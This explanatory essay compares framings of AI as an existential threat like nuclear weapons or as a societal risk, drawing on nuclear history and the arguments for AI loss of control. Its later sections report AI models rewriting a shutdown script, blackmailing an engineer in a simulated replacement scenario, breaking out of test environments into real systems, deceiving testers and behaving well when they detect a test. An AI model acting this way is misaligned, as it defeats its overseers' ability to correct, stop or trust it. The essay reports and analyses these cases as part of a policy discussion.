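# Is AI an existential threat like atomic energy, or a societal one? The arguments and their effect on policy

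## What existential and societal risk mean, and how atomic energy entered the debate

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, diagnosing an illness or planning a task. Since 2023, some of its developers and many scientists, officials and campaigners have compared its dangers to those of nuclear weapons. Others see AI as a fast-moving but ordinary technology whose risks fall on jobs, rights, security and public institutions. A government that expects AI to resemble nuclear weapons will think about treaties, inspections and limits on who may build it, while one that expects it to resemble electricity will think about product law, the courts and retraining.

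Some of the dispute is over facts about AI. Some of it arises because "existential", "societal" and "atomic" each have more than one meaning, and people on opposite sides often mean different things by them.

### The kinds of risk

The most influential definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) applies the term to any risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This is broader than extinction risk, which covers only the death of every human. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have achieved, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers, or because an advanced civilisation gets stuck in a bad state that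 nobody can undo.

To explain why these outcomes belong in a class of their own, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment about nuclear war from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for a billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, at roughly a century each, the future holds about 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. The calculation assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone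 who rejects that assumption will still dread extinction, but has much less reason to set it apart from a war that kills billions.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of worldwide death or destruction that humanity would survive. Societal risk is the risk of harm to jobs, rights, safety, public debate or institutions, which need not threaten humanity's survival. The examples below illustrate these terms and are not forecasts.

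| Kind of risk | AI example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | An AI system beyond human control kills everyone | Soot from burning cities cools the planet so far that nobody survives the famine |
| Existential, without extinction | People live on but can never again correct or direct the AI systems that run the world | Survivors of a nuclear war never rebuild a civilisation |
| Global catastrophic | A group uses AI to design a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions | A nuclear war kills hundreds of millions, and the world recovers |
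| Societal | Hiring software turns applicants away because of their race | A reactor accident, such as Chernobyl in 1986, empties towns and destroys trust in the authorities |

In a December 2022 law, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A future in which everyone lives but nobody can stop the machines in charge would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but at most a global catastrophic one under the law. The law lists nuclear war by name and covers AI only through a phrase about emerging technologies. In an assessment for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND listed AI separately as one of six threats, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

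Philosophers have not settled what counts as an existential catastrophe either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by what actually followed or by the prospects at the time. Suppose a nuclear war leaves ten million survivors who are very unlikely to rebuild, but they do. The war may have been an existential catastrophe if judged by the survivors' prospects, but not if judged by the outcome. In policy discussions the confusion is usually more basic, and the think tank CNAS (2024) urged AI companies, officials and journalists to distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential".

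### What "atomic energy" can refer to

In the decade after 1945, "atomic energy" was the everyday term for anything produced by splitting the atom, including bombs and power stations. The US Atomic Energy Commission made the country's warheads and later licensed its reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, dates from 1957, and International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* traces it to the "deep fears and expectations" of the period. In 2019, Microsoft founder Bill Gates grouped AI with nuclear technology as "both promising and dangerous", according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

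A person who compares AI to atomic energy may be making any of several claims. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history and finds that they rely on quite different parts of it. Some cover the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, while others cover Cold War strategy, international agencies or the domestic regulation of reactors. Four uses of the analogy stand out in public debate.

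One point of comparison is destructive power. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Elon Musk has rated the risk from AI "significantly higher" than the risk from nuclear weapons. Similar fears about the atomic bomb go back to its first years.

Another comparison is to the arms race, with the United States and China replacing the United States and the Soviet Union. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because most of what companies and countries compete over is not a weapon, but that they do apply it to military uses of AI.

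When politicians and company heads compared AI to atomic energy in 2023, they had international control in mind. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a similar proposal.

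The model for safety regulation is the nuclear power station. Altman has also suggested an American AI regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees reactors. When Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left in 2024 to start a company named Safe Superintelligence, he said that "safe" meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the content moderation that internet firms call "trust and safety", according to GZERO Media's *what is safe superintelligence*.

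A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Klyman and Piliero agree that both technologies pose catastrophic risks and involve competition between great powers, but they reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI policy because private firms in many countries build AI and anyone can copy a released model. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, since policymakers can still learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Much of the argument since 2023 has been misdirected because an objection to one use of the analogy does not refute the others.

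### The extinction statement of May 2023

The comparison reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The signatories drew as much notice as the wording. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning and winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of the three leading AI companies of the time also signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities and several people who know nuclear risk well, such as Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, and Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has spent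 decades modelling nuclear winter.

The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk ranks AI with nuclear war as a priority, which is weaker than claiming that the two are equally dangerous. The headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made the stronger claim that the risk of extinction from AI is "on scale with nuclear war". Readers have often mistaken the headline's claim for the statement's.

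The statement lists nuclear war among "other societal-scale risks", and the word "other" means that extinction from AI is one too. The signatories used "societal-scale" to describe how much of society a disaster would affect. In the later debate, "societal" came to mean a kind of harm, such as harm to workers, voters or defendants, and people began to contrast it with "existential". The statement does not make that contrast. Its sponsors also wrote in the press release that the world must deal with the harms AI already causes, and Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, named malicious use and misinformation among them.

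The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, and does not explain how extinction would come about. The centre kept it short so that people who disagreed about much else could voice concern together. The brevity also left critics free to attack the comparisons. In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, a reply published by the Washington think tank ITIF, David Moschella objected that AI is not primarily a military technology. He argued that climate change would have been a better parallel, because it is a by-product of something useful and its dangers build up slowly. His main objection was to the tone, since bombs and viruses strike suddenly and mentioning them implies a need for haste.

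### Frames and securitisation

That complaint is about framing. Entman's *Framing* (1993), a widely used account from communication research, describes it as selecting some aspects of a matter and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain one.

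Frames for AI seldom differ so cleanly, because they usually involve different factual claims as well, but the four parts are still easy to find. In the nuclear frame, the problem is human survival, the cause is a race to build ever stronger systems, the fault lies with those who race, and the remedy is an authority that can inspect and forbid. In a civil-rights frame, the problem is a person wrongly refused a loan or a job, the cause is a careless company, and the remedy is a regulator or a lawsuit. A frame suggests who should act, how soon and with what powers, often before anyone has argued for those things. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), a comment from the institute Chatham House published by Wired-Gov, argues that the nuclear parallel distorts the conversation about regulation in this way.

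Securitisation is a special and stronger case. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it. A powerful actor declares that something with a claim to survival, such as a nation, faces an existential threat, and therefore asks for measures outside ordinary politics. This declaration is called a "securitising move", and it succeeds only if the relevant audience, such as voters, legislators or generals, accepts both the threat and the measures. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, but governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

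Describing an issue as securitised does not settle whether the danger is real. Some critics of the theory hold that climate change is so grave that governments should securitise it.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, regard talk of existential and systemic risk from AI as a securitising move. The 2023 statement fits this description only in part, because it names a threat to survival but asks for priority rather than emergency powers. Such moves may be more likely to succeed when the technology is unfamiliar. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) proposes that people who use a product daily judge it by experience and resist talk of mortal danger, while claims about distant and abstract systems meet less resistance. If that is right, superintelligence is easier to securitise than a phone chatbot. The proposal is plausible, but it rests more on theory than on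 tests with AI.

Politicians have already acted on the view that AI is an existential threat. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical of one main argument for AI catastrophe, cites the summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and SB 1047, a safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. Most existing rules, however, treat AI as a societal risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticises them for addressing consumer safety, discrimination, privacy and free expression piecemeal and never addressing AI as an existential threat.

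### AI in late 2026, and four views of it

AI systems have changed a great deal since the statement. By December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents, carrying out long series of steps with little supervision, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. More than a billion people use it. The methods for making it act as its developers intend remain imperfect.

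Each side can find support in that list. Mass use of AI resembles the spread of electricity or the internet. AI that does AI research is closer to a warning sign of a real break with the past. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes that sign as systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight. The paper argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst cases and earlier general-purpose technologies in its ordinary ones, and that policy has to allow for both. Most participants in the debate lean more firmly toward one of four views.

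- **A threat like nuclear weapons:** advanced AI could escape human control, or put mass killing within many people's reach, so that human survival is at stake as it is in a nuclear war, or more so.
- **An ordinary technology:** AI will spread through the economy as electricity and computing did, and institutions can manage its harms with standards, liability and law as they go.
- **Present harms first:** discrimination, surveillance, lost work and other damage that AI already does should come before speculative disasters, which draw attention away from it.
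- **Societal damage that accumulates:** the danger is, in the words of Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", until people have lost the institutions and the agency they would need to recover.

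## How far atomic energy was seen as a threat to human survival

The physicists who first warned about atomic energy mostly feared losing a war. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in London, realised in 1933 that neutrons might set off a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1936 he assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their work secret too. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work, asking him to withhold any finding that fission releases extra neutrons, which could sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie's group published anyway in the spring of 1939, and its papers helped prompt official interest in a bomb in both Britain and Germany. American physicists did not agree to withhold their results until 1940.

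Szilard helped draft a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The two scientists warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port and some of the surrounding territory. Such a bomb was a danger to a city and, if Germany built it first, to a nation, but they did not suggest that it endangered the human species.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

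In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb existed, a few scientists considered one way such a bomb could kill everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a fission explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Each fusion would release energy and heat the air next to it, and the reaction could in principle spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, went to consult Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two discussed the problem at Compton's lake house in Michigan and concluded that they needed more experiments.

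Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other. Horgan, in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, quotes Bethe's recollection that the reaction proved "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. But nobody had measured the reaction before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. James Conant, a senior science adviser, watched the test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

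The fullest early version of the argument is a classified report that Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin in 1946. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so the three compared two rates. The gain came from nitrogen fusion. The loss came from X-rays, which fast electrons give off when nuclei deflect them and which escape because air is transparent to them. They called the ratio the safety factor:

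safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, compared the energy that burning air would lose with the energy it would produce. If the ratio of loss to production is above 1, the reaction dies out. Where a quantity was unknown, the report used the value that made ignition easiest, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the ratio fell no lower than about 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million.

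The report nonetheless left open the possibility of some less simple mode of burning, and called further work "highly desirable". In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that the experimenters did not learn why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, settled the question by calculating that igniting the oceans would require twenty times their actual content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

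The best-known number from this episode comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, and it is unreliable. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Teller and his colleagues gave no odds.

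Compton's attitude to the risk is clearer than his estimate of it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him telling Buck that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. He set extinction apart from every other disaster, as Parfit later did. But the few people who weighed the risk did so in secret, and Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought this secrecy was dangerous. Before the underwater bomb test of 1946, he warned that the public might turn against science if scientists seemed careless about even a tiny chance of catastrophe.

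### The plans for international control

Once the scientists had put ignition aside, they worried mainly about an arms race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told Winston Churchill and Roosevelt that only international control of atomic energy could prevent one. The same year, a group at the Chicago laboratory called for "efficient international supervision" in the Jeffries Report, quoted in Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*.

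The Franck Report of June 1945 made the case in more detail. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, wrote it with six Chicago colleagues, including Szilard. They reasoned that other countries already knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years. The country could not corner the world's uranium, and it had no defence against atomic attack, which would especially endanger its crowded cities. Safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. They proposed showing the bomb to other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. Within days, a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that no such demonstration was likely to end the war.

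Franck's group asked officials to imagine an attack a thousand times worse than Pearl Harbor on every major American city. The group justified its radical remedy by citing national security, not the risk of human extinction.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how international control of atomic energy became official American policy within months of Hiroshima. In December 1945 Joseph Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The State Department then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-in-command, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to draw up a plan. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of it, and they finished in March 1946.

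Oppenheimer and his colleagues assumed that inspection alone would fail. A country with its own uranium plants could switch from producing power to making bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The group therefore wanted to forbid nations from doing the dangerous work and give it to a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would also study weapons. It would spread its plants among many countries so that, if the scheme broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would get them all. Nations could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the group wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

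Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen to represent the United States at the UN commission, rewrote the plan before presenting it in June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, offered a different one.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal (March 1946) | Baruch (June 1946) | Gromyko (June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The UN authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them; the authority licenses or inspects | No international ownership |
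| Plants that can make bomb material | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | Nations keep them but promise not to make bombs |
| American bombs | The United States hands them over in phases, once the authority exists | The United States gives up little until the later stages | All countries destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violators | No fixed penalty; a seizure of plants would warn everyone else | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
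| Security Council veto | Left open | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The order of the steps mattered more than the final state, because each side was asking the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the Americans still had their bombs and could walk away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko instead asked the Americans to disarm before anyone could reliably check on the Soviet Union.

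The veto, on which Baruch chose to fight, was probably worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, and whatever it could learn about the American programme. Both kept working on bombs throughout. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

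The effort was at least partly sincere. The consultants believed in their plan, and influential Americans seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Others had more practical reasons for supporting cooperation. Secretary of State James Byrnes came to favor it after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the effort to fail, including conflicting interests in many parts of the world, mistrust that had grown since early 1945, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring while the consultants were at work.

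### A danger to humanity or to the nation

People disagreed at the time about how much the bomb had changed. In a February 1946 speech quoted by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Oppenheimer said the bomb had "made the prospect of future war unendurable". The strategist Bernard Brodie drew a more practical conclusion that year, writing that the military had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". This was an early statement of deterrence, in which a country keeps its bombs to frighten others out of attacking.

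Others thought the fear was exaggerated. Stalin told a British journalist in 1946 that the bomb could frighten people with weak nerves but could not settle a war. He was rushing to build one, so his public calm is poor evidence of what he believed. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1948, argued that year that atomic bombs alone would not decide a war between great powers. His doubts are harder to dismiss because they fitted the weapons of the day. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, which could have killed enormous numbers of people but could not have ended civilisation.

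The Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947 on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which former Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago had founded in 1945 to warn the public. The artist Martyl Langsdorf designed the cover and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight, largely because it looked right on the page. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. The people who set the clock have always chosen the time to express their alarm and have never calculated it from a probability.

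The political scientist Nathan Sears made this period one of three cases in his doctoral dissertation, which asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. His summary, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, bases the answer on securitisation. Securitisation ordinarily concerns a threat to a nation, while macrosecuritisation concerns a threat to something larger, in this case humanity as a whole. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it, so action depends on whether the great powers agree.

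Sears argued that leaders hear a new technology described both as a danger to all of humanity and as a means of staying ahead of a rival nation. Which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when fear of the other side outweighs fear of the weapon. Sears found this pattern in the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, and applied the same theory to the treaty banning biological weapons and to AI since 2014.

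Much of the record fits the view that people saw atomic energy mainly as a threat to their own country. Even advocates of international control, such as Franck's group, often argued from American safety, and Baruch changed the plan to reduce the risk to the United States. It is harder to show that this national view caused international control to fail. Leaders who cared only about human survival could still have refused to disarm first if they had no way to detect cheating. Because so many causes could each have been enough to produce the failure, we cannot tell from this case alone which of them did.

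Scholars also disagree about whether the language of security helps. In *We're all going to die?* (2026), Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist who served on Sears's doctoral committee, describes Sears's concept of "survival interdependence", the idea that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not it recognizes this. Sears wanted "existential security" to be a separate aim alongside national security, because he thought that treating threats to human survival as national ones could make them worse. In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson objects that Sears took a largely positive view of security as a framework for politics. The concern is fair, since particular governments would still hold any emergency powers claimed for humanity.

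### From blast to fallout to soot

The hydrogen bomb made the fear for human survival more plausible. It draws much of its energy from fusion, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission opposed a crash programme to build one, and most of them wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further and called its very existence "a danger to humanity as a whole". Three months later Truman ordered the work to continue. There had been less argument before the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes that no public debate preceded it and that Truman, as vice-president, had not known what the Manhattan Project was for.

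Scientists now also saw how fallout, the radioactive debris that winds carry away from an explosion, could kill people worldwide. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, written at Los Alamos, Reines (1947) had already estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Szilard had worried in 1939 about the threat to a port, but in a radio discussion in February 1950 he said that hydrogen bombs containing about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, built to spread as much radioactivity as possible, could kill everyone on Earth.

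On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had expected a yield of six megatons and got fifteen, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the caption in the *Bulletin*'s 2025 reprint of Bethe's *1950*. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

Bravo was the background to the manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in July 1955. Einstein had signed it in the last days of his life, and nine other scientists also signed, including Bridgman and Joliot-Curie, who had turned down Szilard's request for secrecy. The signatories feared that if a war used many hydrogen bombs, fallout would bring "universal death", quickly for a minority and slowly for the rest. None of the experts they relied on would say that the worst results were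 certain, only that they were possible. The signatories called for the abolition of war itself, because they expected governments to break any ban on the weapons once fighting began.

Concern later shifted from fallout to smoke. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated in *Science* that soot from burning cities could block the sun and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. A group of biologists writing in the same issue concluded that human extinction "cannot be excluded". In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a better model, found milder cooling, and judged the apocalyptic version to have a "vanishingly low level of probability". Since 2007 other modellers have found that the soot would rise higher and stay up for years, and recent estimates of deaths from the resulting famine run into billions, though only a minority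 expect extinction.

By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union had close to 60,000 warheads between them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a paper in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, focuses on when the danger was recognised. When the bomb was new and would have been easiest to stop, people could not agree on whether it threatened humanity. Truman was only half persuaded that it did, and Stalin seems never to have taken the idea seriously. By the time the danger was widely accepted, alliances and military plans depended on the weapons. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the social scientist David Collingridge, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows enough about its effects to see the need for control.

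A second reason the paper gives for why the weapons have lasted is that people believe they make major wars rarer, but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. If the chance of failure were, purely for illustration, a constant 1% a year, the risk would be about 4% over a president's four-year term but 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century. Each generation therefore gets the benefit and leaves most of the risk to later ones. This fits surveys from the Cold War and since, in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them but did not name it among their country's main problems.

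The argument depends on deterrence eventually failing, and nobody knows the true annual risk of nuclear war or whether it is falling. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war will look at the same history and think the risk was reasonable. By contrast, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that the threat of nuclear war already puts humanity in a state of emergency, and blames the existing international order for preserving the weapons.

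### What a single case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing lessons from how the attempt at international control of atomic weapons ended, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the outcome. A single case can't show how often such proposals fail, but it can show that they are possible. Within a year of Hiroshima, a great power formally proposed putting its most important weapon under international ownership. Anyone who considers a similar proposal for AI unthinkable has to explain why a government was willing to make one then.

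This history also gives some idea of how well experts foresee how a new technology might kill. They were right early on that the bomb would lead to an arms race, but they were much less reliable about extinction. The first mechanism they considered, igniting the atmosphere, was impossible. The one that now worries researchers most, soot blocking sunlight, went almost unnoticed for nearly forty years. Sceptics about AI risk can cite the false alarm, and pessimists can cite the danger that was overlooked. Humanity's survival since 1945 does not show that the fears were unfounded, because nobody would be left to consider the question if humanity had died out.

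Some of the conditions of 1946 are missing today. People had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the war had made them receptive to drastic ideas. Governments owned atomic technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. The Modern War Institute adds that American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and some officials still refused to believe the result; no such physical test will detect the arrival of superintelligence. Gunitsky doubts that deterrence carries over to AI, because a system out of human control has no cities or population to threaten.

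Teller and his colleagues knew the physical laws that governed whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, so they could choose pessimistic values for every unknown and still show that the reaction would die out. Their calculation may be the hardest part of this history to repeat for AI, because nobody has a comparable equation for an AI system.

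## The view that AI threatens human survival as nuclear weapons do, or more

People who think AI could end humanity base their argument on how developers build AI and on what almost any capable system would have reason to do. Malo Bourgon made this case in November 2025 to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since the 2000s. Bourgon warned that if the race to superintelligence continues with anything like today's techniques, "the default outcome is that we'll lose control", and that humanity will probably die out as a result.

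Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. The argument that it could happen has four premises.

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at every kind of mental work.
2. Its aims may not match what people want.
3. A system more capable than people could resist their attempts to correct it.
4. Competition will push developers to build such a system before anyone knows how to control it.

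The conclusion depends on all four. If AI always accepted correction, for instance, its makers could fix any mismatch they noticed in its aims.

### Whether AI will exceed human ability

The leading companies are openly trying to build AI that surpasses people. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a system more skilled than the most capable humans, which can complete a task lasting weeks on its own. Bourgon told MPs that such a system would differ in kind from earlier machines, which each automated particular tasks, because it could "automate the process of automation". AI might then improve itself much faster than human researchers could improve it. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that no company had announced a working self-improving AI, though Anthropic and OpenAI were using AI to automate parts of model development.

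Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI, thinks today's systems already understand language in much the way people do. He spent most of his opening statement to a Canadian Senate committee on this point, because he thinks accepting it makes AI far more frightening (Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He also told the senators that progress might be slowed by shortages of chips, energy or training data, or by the need for a new scientific idea.

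Forecasts in this field have a poor record. Hinton conceded that his 2016 prediction about radiologists had failed, since hospitals adopted AI and radiologists now use it to read many more images. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away.

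AI's results in mathematics since then make it hard to argue that machines cannot outdo specialists at difficult thinking. These results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. Because a computer can check a proof, an AI system can practise mathematics endlessly and learn from its mistakes, but it cannot practise running a government or winning a war in that way.

### Whether its aims will match ours

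Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but developers of modern AI adjust an enormous network of numbers by trial and error until the system performs well, and they understand little of what happens inside it. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that reliably align them, meaning make them want what people want.

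That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). One incident was an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for this, but the companies were testing the models' hacking skills at the time, so the incidents look more like a task pursued too far than like hostility to people.

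Yoshua Bengio traces more familiar harms to the same flaw. He told the same Senate committee in March 2026 that AI systems have goals of their own, which sometimes depart from their instructions. He discussed both chatbots that had led vulnerable people to harm themselves and models that deceive their testers. This argument is effective with legislators because it connects a remote danger to cases already before the courts. It also shows that the harm from badly matched aims can be limited.

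Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports a more hopeful claim from company executives, that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the exceptions can be more serious. Bengio's evidence suggests that good behaviour may not settle the matter, because the most advanced models often appear to recognise when they are being tested and may behave well for that reason. Researchers have seen models mention being tested in their output. This weakens the fair objection that Bengio's reasoning treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger but gives good behaviour no weight.

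### Why a capable system might resist

Proponents of this view argue that an AI system could have reasons to resist human control even without a will to live. Suppose its goal is to finish a piece of research. Being switched off or given a different goal would leave the research unfinished, so the system has a reason to prevent both. More money and computing power would help, so it has a reason to acquire them. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Researchers call these shared intermediate aims convergent instrumental drives.

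Bourgon says this was theory ten years ago and that experiments now support it. He told Buckley Beacon's *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (2026) that when developers tried to shut down one model, it rewrote the shutdown script. An MP read the House of Commons committee an account of another experiment, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned from emails in a simulated office that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, and tried to blackmail the engineer.

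Testers invented these situations, and Bourgon grants that the behaviour still looks "kind of silly", since the models often write out their plans where anyone can read them. A more basic objection is that a system has little reason to resist being switched off if its only goal is the task in front of it, or if it is indifferent to shutdown. Those who fear loss of control reply that companies want AI that pursues goals for weeks at a time, and that nobody has a dependable way to train such AI to be indifferent to shutdown.

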